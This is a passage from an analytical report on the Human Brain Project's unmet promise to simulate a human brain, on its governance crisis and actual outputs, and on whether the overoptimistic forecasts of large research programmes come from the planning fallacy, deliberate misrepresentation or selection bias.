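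Markram defended this method by pointing out that when his team swapped in different neurons of the same types or moved them around, individual connections changed but the overall pattern did not. If brains of one species share such a pattern, a sample of cells might be enough to reconstruct it. He wrote in ERCIM News, a European computing magazine, that the project would therefore "not need to measure every single neuron, synapse, molecule, and gene".

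To make the model active, the computer solves equations for each cell. The basic ones come from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked them out in Cambridge in the early 1950s. In simplified form:

C × dV/dt = g₁(E₁ − V) + g₂(E₂ − V) + …

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Each term on the right is the current through one kind of channel, a pore for particular charged atoms. g measures how many of those channels are open, and E is the voltage at which their current stops. Some channels open when V rises and let in current that raises V further, which produces the sudden electrical spike that neurons use as a signal.

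The computer calculates the voltage in steps of 0.025 milliseconds, so one second of activity takes 40,000 steps. If the net current would raise the voltage by 1 millivolt per millisecond, the computer adds 0.025 millivolts, works out which channels are now open and calculates again. Because the voltage differs along a neuron's branches, detailed models divide each cell into many segments and repeat the calculation for each one. Markram said that only "a handful of equations" was necessary, but that each neuron needed about as much computing power as a laptop.

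The last stage in the 2010 proposal was to scale up through rats, mice, cats and monkeys to humans, applying the rules learned from each species to the next.

### 86 billion neurons

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. At one laptop per neuron, Markram would have needed 86 billion laptops. The proposal asked for a supercomputer at least a thousand times more powerful than the largest in 2010, with correspondingly large storage. Markram expected computers to reach a billion billion calculations per second by 2018, which he thought "more than enough to build realistic models of the brain". Popular Science's *European Researchers Win $1.3 Billion To Simulate The Human Brain* (2013) noted that such a computer did not exist yet, and that Blue Brain had modelled only about a million neurons.

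Suppose, using round numbers invented for illustration, that each neuron has 300 segments and that updating a segment takes 100 calculations. At 40,000 steps per simulated second, simulating 86 billion neurons would take about 100 billion billion calculations for each second of brain activity. A machine of that speed would need 100 seconds to do this, even without the synapses. That is fast enough for short experiments, but simulating a year of learning would take a century. The proposal was to save time by modelling the less active neurons more crudely.

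Memory would be less of a problem. If the program stored 100 bytes for each synapse, 100 trillion synapses would take up 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes), about a hundredth of the storage requested in the proposal.

In 2022, the American supercomputer Frontier became the first officially ranked machine to reach the speed Markram had predicted, four years later than he forecast. That error was fairly small compared with the others in this report. The project might only have been late if computing power had been its main obstacle.

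### The objections and Markram's replies

Most critics thought the main obstacle was missing knowledge. Frégnac and Laurent pointed out that neuroscientists had no detailed map of the connections between neurons, or "connectome", to guide a simulation of the human brain. The consortium replied, in effect, that it could predict much of what nobody had measured. According to Haueis and Slaby's *Brain in the Shell*, the consortium asserted in its plans that past research had already produced most of the necessary data.

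Some features of the brain are easier to predict than others. A rule such as "these two types of cell connect one time in ten" describes an average, which may well be similar in everyone. But a person's memories probably depend on which particular cells have strong connections, so two people with the same averages can have entirely different memories. A model built from averages might reproduce the general rhythms of brain tissue without containing anything a person has learned.

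Even a complete map of the brain's connections might not have been enough to simulate it. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and by 2014 its wiring diagram had been available for almost thirty years. Biologists still could not simulate the worm's behaviour convincingly, partly because a wiring diagram does not show how strong each connection is or what each cell does with its signals.

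The model also has a very large number of adjustable parameters. With 50 types of neuron, there are 2,500 possible kinds of connection. If each needs only a frequency and a strength, that makes 5,000 parameters, not counting those for the channels in the membranes. With so many parameters, researchers can fit the model to the same recordings in many different ways.

This matters for drug research, one of the project's main selling points. Suppose that in one model of a neuron, other cells excite it with a strength of 5 and inhibit it with a strength of 3, while in another model the strengths are 12 and 10. The net effect is 2 in both, so both might fit a recording of how often the cell fires. But if a simulated drug halves the inhibition, the net effect becomes 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 in the first model and 12 − 5 = 7 in the second. The recording cannot show which prediction is right, and more computing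 power would not help. Researchers would have to measure the inhibition in the laboratory.

Critics also complained that the project had no hypotheses to test, which made it hard to know what would count as success. The 2010 proposal did suggest comparing the model's behaviour with experimental data as a "litmus test". For example, the consortium would connect the model to a robot and see whether it could get round obstacles or remember where it had found a reward. But the proposal did not specify how close the match had to be, or by when.

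Other neuroscientists doubted that a perfect copy would explain anything. Grace Lindsay asked in Ed Yong's *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) what anyone would learn from having a brain in a computer instead of in a skull. Anne Churchland, who studied how brains combine sight and sound, could model this process with hundreds of thousands of neurons and did not see what 70 billion would add. The sceptics Yong interviewed did not object to simulating parts of the brain, but they wanted to start with a question and include only the detail needed to answer it.

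Markram replied that the simulation was an instrument, like a new telescope. He told Yong that, despite the talk, he had never intended it to do much by itself. Scientists would use it to test ideas without experimenting on animals. This is a reasonable answer to Lindsay's first point, because a researcher can record every cell of a simulated brain, switch off one type of connection, then restore it and try something else. Such a copy would be very useful even if nobody understood it at first.

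But the experiments are only informative if the copy is accurate in the respects that matter. Lindsay thought this made the argument circular, since researchers would need to understand the brain extremely well before they could build the model that was supposed to help them understand it. Markram expected to solve this problem gradually, by using each version of the model to improve the next. That could work if laboratories kept checking the model's predictions against real brains.

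Several of the project's scientists later compared brain simulation to weather forecasting, in which local physics and chemistry produce an accurate global forecast. Adrienne Fairhall, a neuroscientist with a background in physics, thought the comparison failed because a brain is "built to be about other things", such as the world an animal sees and moves through. The planned robots would have partly met this objection by giving the model a body. The comparison is also weak because forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and have used those results to correct their models for decades.

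### The revolt of July 2014

The project started in October 2013 under Markram, the physicist Karlheinz Meier and the neurologist Richard Frackowiak. In the spring of 2014 the executive board revealed its plan for the second, much larger phase. The project would drop research on monkeys and other primates, cut back experimental work and dissolve the part that studied cognitive abilities such as memory and decision-making. The 18 scientists who led that part, including its director, resigned.

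The board's choice was scientifically odd because critics mainly worried that nobody would check the simulations against real brains, and the board was now removing many of the people who could have done so. Frégnac and Laurent thought the project was turning into "an expensive database-management project" and that well-known laboratories had given it credibility, only to be pushed out.

On 7 July critics sent the Commission an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). It had 154 signatures that morning, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). Three days later it had more than 500, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014), and it eventually had more than 800. The first signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel prize that autumn. The 2010 proposal had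 listed at least six of the first signatories, including Edvard Moser, as scientists interested in taking part, so not all the critics had disliked the idea from the start.

The letter focused on the review that would decide whether the project received its next round of funding. *Human European Brain Project* (Castano, 2014) reproduces the demands in full. The signatories wanted the reviewers to have no role in the project, and their names and findings to be published. They wanted the panel to make binding decisions about the whole project and each part of it, including how to divide the money, and some of its members to stay on to supervise the work. If the Commission could not arrange this, they wanted it to spend the money on ordinary neuroscience grants instead.

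The signatories also threatened a boycott, pledging not to apply for "partnering projects", for which scientists would raise money in their own countries. The threat was effective because the Commission had designed the flagships to rely on these projects. It planned to pay the core project about €50 million a year and expected partnering projects to bring in a similar sum. Without them, the Human Brain Project stood to lose both money and experimental data.

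The project's leaders replied that the letter had "saddened" them, but they invited the signatories to a scientific discussion (The NESS, 2014). Frackowiak defended the project as "a CERN for the brain". Frégnac and Laurent answered that physicists build CERN's machines to collect new data and test precise hypotheses, while the Human Brain Project would mostly process existing data without such hypotheses.

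Robert Madelin replied for the Commission on 18 July. He described the central aim as "a world-class experimental facility" for studying the brain, and left the exact scope to "the project itself". This was an awkward position for a funder, because the signatories were objecting to how the project's leaders had used their freedom to set the scope.

### The mediators' report and the new aims

Philippe Gillet, a senior EPFL official, became president of the project's board of directors in September 2014. The next month the board asked Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, to mediate, according to FLAG-ERA's *Human Brain Project Board Of funders* (2015).

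The board began to change the project before the mediators had finished. On 26 February 2015 it voted to abolish the three-person executive committee of Markram, Meier and Frackowiak that had run the project, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015). The Commission published its own review in March. The reviewers saw decent progress in some parts but told the project to "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations", according to Science|Business' *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says* (2015). Markram called the recommendations constructive.

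The mediators' 53-page report followed on 19 March and was much blunter. All but two of the committee's 27 scientists agreed with the critics on almost every point, though at least one member, Peter Dayan of University College London, had signed the letter, so the committee was not entirely neutral. The committee found that Markram and other board members had helped decide on funding for their own research. Markram also sat on all the advisory boards that he reported to as an executive. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, quotes the committee's view that leaving out cognitive neuroscience "undercuts the ambitions" of simulating the brain.

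On the science, the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) quotes the mediators as calling the project visionary but "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain". They also thought it had promised too much for medicine. But they fully supported its plans for shared databases, mathematical models and software. Many of the critics did too, so most neuroscientists would have accepted a less exciting version of the project from the start.

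The board adopted the main recommendations. Markram lost his place in the executive leadership, and a 22-member board took over the committee's powers. Every group, including his, had to reapply for funding every two years. At the end of October 2015 the Commission signed a new agreement that brought cognitive neuroscience back into the core project and guaranteed funding until at least 2019.

The project's science changed less than its management. Science|Business' *€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract* (2015) reports that four new projects, chosen in a more open competition, would share €8.9 million over two years. That is about 9% of what the Commission expected to pay over the same period, at €50 million a year. Dayan was pleased with the new governance but thought only a "minor-to-modest fraction" of the scientific advice had led to real change. Alexandre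 Pouget, a neuroscientist in Geneva who had also signed the letter, could not tell from the agreement whether the project would rethink its simulation of the brain. He said the mediators had judged the simulation not credible.

Over the next few years the project's aim shifted, and it came to present itself mainly as a provider of data and tools that other scientists could use to build their own models. By July 2019, when Markram's ten years ended, nobody had simulated a human brain. He told Yong that "political resistance" had slowed the work considerably but would not stop it. He gave no new date.

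## What did the Human Brain Project achieve with its money?

The Human Brain Project received €607 million and closed in September 2023 without simulating a human brain. The EU supplied €406 million of the money, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The project's *Spotlights on major achievements* lists more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions and more than 2,500 publications.

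The announced €1 billion never arrived, mostly because the EU's partners paid less than planned. If each side's planned half was €500 million, the EU paid 81% of its share, while national governments and other partners paid €201 million, or 40% of theirs. (The gap may be smaller, since the accounts may leave out some projects that countries funded separately.)

The Human Brain Project's money paid for many fairly ordinary research jobs rather than one giant machine. Spread over ten years and 500 people, €607 million comes to about €120,000 per researcher per year, which is not unusual for a scientist with equipment and overheads.

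### An atlas and a shared platform

The digital brain atlas is probably the project's most solid result. Researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cells, scanned the slices and reassembled them in three dimensions. They could then draw borders where the arrangement of cells changes. Because these borders differ from person to person, the researchers mapped several brains and calculated how likely each point is to belong to a given area. If a point lies in an area in seven of ten brains, for example, the atlas gives it a 70% chance of belonging there.

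The atlas covers more than 200 areas, including six in the prefrontal cortex that nobody had identified before. It has also helped research on disease. In one study, researchers compared 73 people with depression and 73 healthy people and found the most telling differences in one part of the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain. Standard anatomical landmarks do not separate that part from its neighbour.

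The atlas includes BigBrain, a model of one person's brain at nearly cellular resolution, which Katrin Amunts and colleagues published in June 2013, four months before the project started. Amunts later became the project's scientific director.

The atlas is available through EBRAINS, an online platform that the project launched in 2019. EBRAINS also offers about 160 software tools, more than 1,000 datasets and access to supercomputers. By September 2023 it had 8,475 users from about 1,500 institutions. The European Commission's 2024 assessment warned that these figures do not separate regular users from people who logged in once, and that nobody knew exactly how many users came from outside the project. About 1,500 people a month used the human atlas in 2024, which is better evidence of regular use. A separate platform for sharing hospital data had few users.

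John Ngai, who directs the American government's BRAIN Initiative and had no obvious reason to overpraise a European programme, called EBRAINS a valuable tool. The platform needs money every year to keep running, and in March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million. It later reopened the competition and granted the money for 2024 to 2026.

### Virtual brains for epilepsy surgery

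Some people with epilepsy have seizures that drugs do not stop. Surgeons can remove the brain tissue where the seizures start, but this stops them in only about half of these patients, a proportion that has barely improved in 50 years. The usual difficulty is finding the right tissue.

Viktor Jirsa, Huifang Wang and colleagues at Aix-Marseille University try to find where a patient's seizures start by modelling the patient's brain. They use one scan to divide the brain into regions and another to estimate how strongly nerve fibres connect them. They model each region with a few equations whose output can switch between normal activity and a seizure, then adjust the model until its seizures resemble those that electrodes recorded in the patient's brain. They use the adjusted model to identify which regions are likely to start seizures and to simulate the effect of removing them.

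This method is very different from Markram's. One set of equations represents a whole region of millions of cells, and the researchers fit the model to the patient instead of waiting for seizures to emerge from the biology of single neurons. The project's most promising medical result therefore drew little on the idea that won its funding. Jirsa says, however, that there would have been no clinical trial without the project.

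*Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, a review of imaging methods, describes a first test of the model on the records of 53 patients. Doctors had also identified about 60% of the regions that the model identified. Surgeons had operated on 25 of the patients. In those who became seizure-free, they had left behind an average of 3% of the regions the model identified, compared with 41% in the others.

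The model may have found tissue that the surgeons missed. But some patients may have had more widespread epilepsy. In those patients, the model would have identified more regions than surgeons could safely remove, and the patients would have done worse whether or not a model was used.

A randomised French trial called EPINOV can separate these explanations. It began in June 2019 and was designed for 356 patients aged 12 to 65. Surgeons see the model's results for only one of the two groups when planning operations, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)*. Jirsa told MedicalExpo e-Magazine that enrolment and treatment were complete, but that the team had to wait a year after surgery to see who remained free of seizures. EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial* gives late 2026 as the expected end of this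 phase, with the analysis to follow. No comparison of the two groups has been published so far.

The trial may not show whether the model improves surgery. The following estimates assume that each group has 178 patients and that all of them have surgery. If the model raises the share of patients who become seizure-free from 50% to 65%, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An increase to 55% would still matter to patients, but the trial has only about a one in six chance of detecting it. Hospitals would also have to wait for tests of the commercial version of the software.

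The project also supported work on implants. Dutch researchers built one that stimulates the brain's visual cortex and may eventually give blind people a crude form of sight. Swiss researchers used implants in the spinal cord to help paralysed patients stand and walk. The project's share of the credit for such results is hard to determine. The assessment lists 12 granted patents "linked to" it, but one of them, for a test of consciousness in unresponsive patients, dates from mid-2013, before the project began.

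### Computers modelled on the brain

The project helped to develop two neuromorphic computers. SpiNNaker, in Manchester, has about a million simple digital processors that exchange short messages, much as neurons exchange spikes. It simulates neurons in one-millisecond steps, at the same speed as a real brain. BrainScaleS, in Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits whose voltages change roughly as a neuron's do, so it doesn't have to calculate the voltage step by step. It runs about 10,000 times faster than living tissue and could simulate a year of learning in 53 minutes. However, its neurons are much simpler than Markram's, and it has far fewer of them than a brain does.

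Both machines came from earlier, smaller projects. The Human Brain Project paid for the software that let outside researchers use them and supported a second generation of chips. A company in Dresden is now commercialising the second-generation SpiNNaker chip.

In 2020 SpiNNaker became the first machine to simulate a standard model of a small patch of cortex in real time. Teams using supercomputers and graphics chips soon did the same with newer hardware, so SpiNNaker's special design has not given it a lasting lead in speed. Its supporters now hope such machines will reduce AI's energy use, but mainstream AI developed on graphics chips. According to the European Commission's experts, the project's original proposal did not mention AI.

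### The rat cortex of 2015

The closest anyone came to Markram's original plan in those years was a simulation of a tiny piece of rat brain, which Markram and colleagues published in the journal Cell in October 2015. Blue Brain, his Swiss project, did most of the work, although the Human Brain Project contributed some money.

The simulation covered about 31,000 neurons in 0.3 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex. The researchers sorted the cells into 55 types by shape, and into 207 when they also considered electrical behaviour. Their rules for placing connections produced about 37 million synapses. A human brain has almost three million times as many neurons as the simulation.

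The model reproduced several laboratory results without anyone adjusting it to fit them. For example, some of its neurons fired in step with their neighbours while others fired independently, as in living animals. When the researchers changed the simulated level of calcium, the whole network switched between synchronised and irregular activity. These results were a success for Markram's method of working from a sample of cells. But networks of much simpler model neurons switch in the same way, so the switch is weak evidence that all the detail was necessary. The model also could not learn and had no body to control.

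The Human Brain Project later simulated larger pieces of the brain, including 789,595 neurons of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. Its researchers also built a map of part of the human hippocampus with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, using an algorithm to fill in the structure from microscope images. The Commission's experts wrote that simulations at the level of cells still needed too much computing power for most researchers to run. They added that the project's whole-brain models, which treat entire regions as units, could not yet represent processes such as cognition.

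### Two verdicts

The Commission published its experts' assessment in September 2024. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* fairly describes the conclusion as "strongly positive". The experts credited the project with a "transformative impact" on several fields and with a new style of "digital neuroscience".

The scientists interviewed by Scientific American a year earlier were less impressed. Yves Frégnac, still a member of the project, called its output "fragmented and mosaic-like" and said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist in Göttingen, would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, thought the project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer.

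Neither side was neutral. Wolf had left the project after signing the open letter of 2014, and Frégnac had criticised its plans in print that year. The five experts worked outside the project, but the Commission department that had funded it appointed them, and all five had helped review the project before. Calling it a failure would have meant admitting that their own reviews had not prevented the failure. Their evidence came largely from the project's reports, the Commission's reviews and interviews with project leaders.

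The Commission asked the panel to judge the project against its specific objectives and those of the flagship scheme. The panel took the specific objective to be a shared computing infrastructure for brain research, and by that standard EBRAINS is a success. The panel also quoted the original grant proposal, which aimed "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". It acknowledged that the brain is still not fully understood, but did not assess whether the project had met this aim or how far it had got towards simulating a brain.

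The two verdicts are closer than they first appear, because the assessment is much more critical in its details than in its summary. The panel found that early research on cognition had produced "no major breakthroughs", that work on brain-inspired AI "appears quite fragmented", and that the robotics research lacked a successful overall strategy. Jirsa, who sat on the project's board, conceded in 2023 that the robotics group still had "zero link" to the more clinical one. Critics, reviewers and a board member all described the same problem, so it was probably real.

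The panel also claimed that smaller projects could not have achieved as much, but it did not compare the results with those of smaller projects. Nobody can know what ordinary neuroscience grants, the alternative in the 2014 letter, would have produced. The histories of BigBrain, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS suggest that small projects can start such work. A large programme seems to have been more useful later, in turning prototypes into services that other laboratories could use.

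### Years late, or decades?

How wrong Markram was in 2009 depends on what counts as simulating a brain. If it only means running as many model neurons as a brain has, his prediction was off by about five years. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai described a network of up to 86 billion neurons, running on about 14,000 graphics chips. After they fitted it to brain scans, it reproduced the changes in blood oxygen that scanners measure. But its neurons had none of the branches and channels that Markram wanted to model, and the scans were far too coarse to show connections between single cells.

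Simulations with detailed neurons are much smaller. In 2025 the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, and Japanese partners simulated a mouse's whole cortex, with about nine million neurons. That is roughly 290 times as many as Blue Brain managed in 2015, and a human brain has about 9,500 times as many again. If simulations kept growing 290-fold every ten years, they would reach human size in about 2041. (Two simulations are hardly a trend, of course, and most of the connections in the mouse model are statistical estimates.)

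Markram had promised a simulated brain that could give a talk, which would take more than the right number of cells. To copy what a particular brain knows, researchers would probably need its wiring. In 2024 an international team published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 another team published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain. The data also included recordings of tens of thousands of the neurons in that cubic millimetre, made while the mouse watched videos.

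Mapping one neuron cost about $16,000 in 1986 and may cost about $1 by 2030, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). At that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $86 billion. The cost per neuron would have halved roughly every three years since 1986. If it kept falling at that pace, mapping a human brain would cost $1 billion by about 2050, which is close to the sum announced for the whole Human Brain Project.

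The price could fall faster than that. As Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing errors. Better software could therefore remove over 95% of the cost, but the imaging would still take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human brain has some 1,200 times as many neurons, so at the same rate those microscopes would need about 6,000 years.

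A brain map is also only a first step towards a working model, as the roundworm has shown. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, said in December 2025 that nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* is more hopeful, reporting that researchers have basic models of nearly all the neurons in the worm and the fly, and estimate that full emulations of a fly and a young zebrafish could be three to eight years away. The State of Brain Emulation Report's *Press & Media* puts the cost of emulating brains with under a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. These estimates come from people who want the work funded, so they may be optimistic too.

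Even if they are right, a working fly brain would arrive at least ten years after Markram's deadline for a human brain, which has about 600,000 times as many neurons. His ten-year claim for the brain he described was almost certainly wrong by decades. The missing €393 million would not have let him meet the deadline, since it would not even have paid for a map of a mouse's brain.

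## Were the promises honest mistakes or a way to win funding?

Markram's ten-year forecast was wrong by decades, but the size of the error does not show whether he believed the forecast. Such an error could be sincere (the planning fallacy) or the result of deliberate exaggeration (strategic misrepresentation). A third possible explanation is selection, in which planners as a group are honest and right on average, but funders mostly choose the ones whose mistakes make their projects look good.

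The three explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What planners privately expect | Forecasts by planners with nothing to gain | Forecasts in rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | What they promise | Too optimistic | Too optimistic |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Less than they promise | About right | Too optimistic |
| Selection | What they promise | About right on average | Too pessimistic on average |

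Rejected proposals would make a good test, but nobody carries them out, so nobody learns how long they would have taken. The evidence has to come instead from what planners privately thought and from how people forecast when they have no reason to exaggerate.

### Sincere underestimates

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in a paper published in 1979. DARPA had sponsored an earlier version, *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), six years before the agency published its own optimistic plan for Strategic Computing. In the 1977 version, they argued that planners concentrate on the steps of their plan and neglect how long similar projects took. A building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, bad weather or similar problems. Each of these is unlikely, but with twenty such risks, each with an independent 5%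 chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 64%.

People who add a margin for delay usually add too little, because they start from the ideal schedule and don't move far from it. Kahneman and Tversky compared such errors to visual illusions, which remain convincing even to people who know about them. They also thought planners were more likely to ignore past cases when a project seemed unique, as all three of these programmes did. They noted that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalised for doing so, which would be hard to explain if every underestimate were an attempt to win funding.

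In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested the idea on 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses. An interviewer phoned the students and asked when they would hand in their theses, when they would if everything went as well as possible, and when they would if everything went as badly as possible.

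| | Average days from the call | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual | 55.5 | – |

The averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the real delay was longer. The students' best estimates were only about a week later than their best-case dates, and more than half of the students missed even their worst-case date. However, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so a forecaster can rank projects well and still be too early about most of them.

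The students had nothing to gain from naming an early date, except perhaps to impress the interviewer. To check whether this motive affected the predictions, Buehler and colleagues asked another group to make predictions about tasks for the coming week, and told some of them that the researchers would compare the predictions with the results. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, the group was 74% sure of finishing its academic projects on time but finished only 37% of them on time.

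In another study, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the task, 7% were about past experience and only 3% were about what might go wrong. The students also tended to blame temporary causes more for their own past delays than for their friends' delays. Someone who blames last month's delay on a broken computer has little reason to expect another delay this month. When students predicted how long somebody else would take, they overestimated.

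*Backward planning* reports that later researchers have found the same bias in many personal, academic and work-related tasks. But a billion-euro programme, unlike a student writing a thesis, has a finance department and outside reviewers to catch the error, so the planning fallacy alone does not explain why nobody corrects the forecast.

### Deliberate underestimates

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish professor of planning, concluded that many planners do not want to correct their excessive optimism. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels, and found that costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of cases. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest estimates should be too high about as often as too low, and should improve as planners gain experience and methods get better. But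 the estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years. They suspected that planners had learned that low estimates help get projects approved.

Cost figures cannot show what anyone intended, so *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* relied on interviews by Martin Wachs, who studied public transport planning in the United States. In case after case, planners, engineers and economists told Wachs that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated costs and raised its passenger forecasts to please a local politician. Researchers seldom get such confessions, but these concern a small number of projects, and Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues likewise wrote that they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause of the underestimates.

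Officials may not have learned from past overruns, which weakens the argument from experience. Large projects take so long that an official may plan only one or two in a career and leave before the results are known, as Kahn, Cooper and Conway did at DARPA. And if Kahneman and Tversky were right that people can know about the illusion and still fall for it, 70 years of overruns may not have corrected it.

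Flyvbjerg later allowed for this possibility. In a 2021 study of 2,062 public projects, he and a co-author wrote that a rationalist would expect people to improve through learning, and contrasted this with a behavioural scientist's view, according to ENR's *Study*. In 2002 Flyvbjerg had treated the lack of learning as evidence of lying, but a stubborn bias would explain it just as well.

### Honest forecasts and disappointed funders

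The argument that honest errors should include both overly optimistic and overly pessimistic forecasts has a different flaw. It holds for all proposed projects taken together, but not for the ones that funders choose.

Suppose six teams apply to build the same machine, and each would need 12 years. They forecast honestly but imperfectly, and their estimates are 8, 10, 11, 13, 14 and 16 years. The average is 12, so the teams as a group are unbiased. If the funder chooses the two fastest, the average promise is 9 years and the projects finish three years late on average. The four rejected teams were too pessimistic on average, at 13.5 years, but nobody finds out. A funder who accepts only the team that promised 8 years gets a four-year delay.

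Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved the general result. Call a project's forecast benefit Y and its actual benefit X. Forecasts are unbiased if the average error over all proposals is zero:

E(Y − X) = 0

If funders accept only projects whose forecast exceeds some threshold c, the average error among the accepted ones is positive:

E(Y − X | Y > c) > 0

This is because a project can pass the threshold either because it is good or because its forecast is too high, and some accepted projects will have passed for the second reason. The error grows as c rises. The result still holds if politics or luck also influences the decision.

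The effect can be large. Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated a choice of 100 projects from the 461 that competed for places in Sweden's transport plan. When the typical error in the estimates was 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than forecast, and when it was 50%, they cost about 30% more. Choosing by forecast was still much better than choosing at random, because good projects tend to have good forecasts. Eliasson and Fosgerau wrote that there is substantial evidence that some planners lie, but that overruns alone do not prove it.

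Selection also makes it harder to interpret Flyvbjerg's finding that railways overrun by more than twice as much as roads. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues pointed out that American states get most of their highway money by formula, without having to compete for it, so road planners have less reason to lie. But less competition also means less selection, so both explanations predict the same difference.

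The bias is greatest when forecast errors are large compared with the real differences between proposals. This is probably common in basic research, where even specialists can disagree by decades about how long something will take.

### What the insiders knew

DARPA's leaders made a public case that differed from their private views. Kahn supplied dates that he thought nobody could know, and he and Cooper presented Japan's Fifth Generation project as a threat although they thought its researchers were far behind. Their use of Japan is the clearest misrepresentation in the three histories, though it concerned the reason for hurrying, not the dates.

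Some of the dates look more sincere. When Clinton Kelly raised the vision researchers' milestones by about 20%, he still thought the resulting schedule was too easy. Someone who only wanted to win funding would have expected less than he promised. But the planning fallacy does not fully explain the schedule either, because it predicts optimism from the people who will do the work, and the researchers were more cautious than Kelly. They may have known more, or they may have wanted milestones they could be sure of meeting. Selection among rival plans had little to do with the optimism, because DARPA wrote only one plan.

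ITER's early figures resemble forecasts based on what the World Bank calls the "EGAP principle" ("everything goes according to plan"). The 2001 cost estimate contained no reserve for surprises, and the 2016 schedule gave the best technically achievable date. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a similar case, the Channel Tunnel. Its 1987 prospectus told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast. They call the prospectus's assurance deception, because investors would have taken a best case for an average. ITER at least warned careful readers by labelling its date as a best case.

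By early 2014 ITER's leaders knew that their official date of 2020 was wrong, since the chair of the council admitted to reporters that the project had no believable schedule. His public admission suggests that he was not trying to hide the problem, and it came more than seven years after the members had approved the project. To show that the founders misled anyone in 2006, a historian would need a private forecast from that time with a later date or a higher price.

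Incentives can also make planners cautious. Pietro Barabaschi took over ITER in 2022, so he could blame the delays on earlier decisions and had good reason to set dates he could beat. This may partly explain why crews are now six months ahead of the 2024 baseline, although they have plainly improved too.

Of the three projects, the Human Brain Project is the most likely to have been chosen because its promises were optimistic, since the European Commission wanted ambitious goals and picked two winners from six finalists. There is also evidence of misrepresentation, because Frégnac, Laurent and others joined despite disagreeing with some of the promises. Whoever described a platform "designed to allow" a simulation of the human brain probably knew that this was safer than promising the simulation itself.

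Markram's sincerity is harder to judge. In 2019 he still expected to succeed and blamed the delay on "political resistance", the sort of outside, temporary cause that the Waterloo students gave for their late projects. But someone who had never believed the date could have given the same excuse.

### When the salesman believes the pitch

The promises may not have been clearly either honest mistakes or a way to win funding. By Christoph Ebell's account, the Human Brain Project's promises grew from meeting to meeting, and perhaps nobody at those meetings ever said anything they knew to be false.

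Access Magazine (2016) made a similar point in reply to Flyvbjerg and his colleagues, arguing that assuming everyone is openly lying trivialises the problem. Promoters who are convinced of their cause "subconsciously" arrive at the estimates they need, and then treat them as beyond serious doubt. If that is right, asking promoters what they believed will not help much, because the incentive has already changed their beliefs.

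A promoter can also be sincere about a project and dishonest about its numbers. In ENR's *Misrepresentation drives projects*, Flyvbjerg wrote that most promoters undoubtedly believe their projects will benefit society, and think this justifies manipulating the figures. So although Markram evidently believed in brain simulation, that is weak evidence that he believed his ten-year timeline. Nor does Cooper's salesmanship give much reason to think he doubted the value of the research.

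An organisation can mislead a funder even if nobody in it lies. Suppose ten scientists in an institute sincerely disagree about how long a project will take, and the director sends only the most optimistic one to speak to the ministry because that scientist is the most persuasive. The ministry never hears from the other nine. An investigator who later interviews the speaker will find that the speaker believed the promise, and the director may not have lied either.

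At DARPA and in the Human Brain Project, people with serious doubts seem to have let bold promises stand because the money depended on them. ITER's leaders seem to have left an official date in place after they had stopped believing it. There is little sign that anyone in the three programmes invented a date they thought impossible, but their conduct was still worse than an honest mistake, because better information was available and did not reach the funders.

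### Promises that help themselves come true

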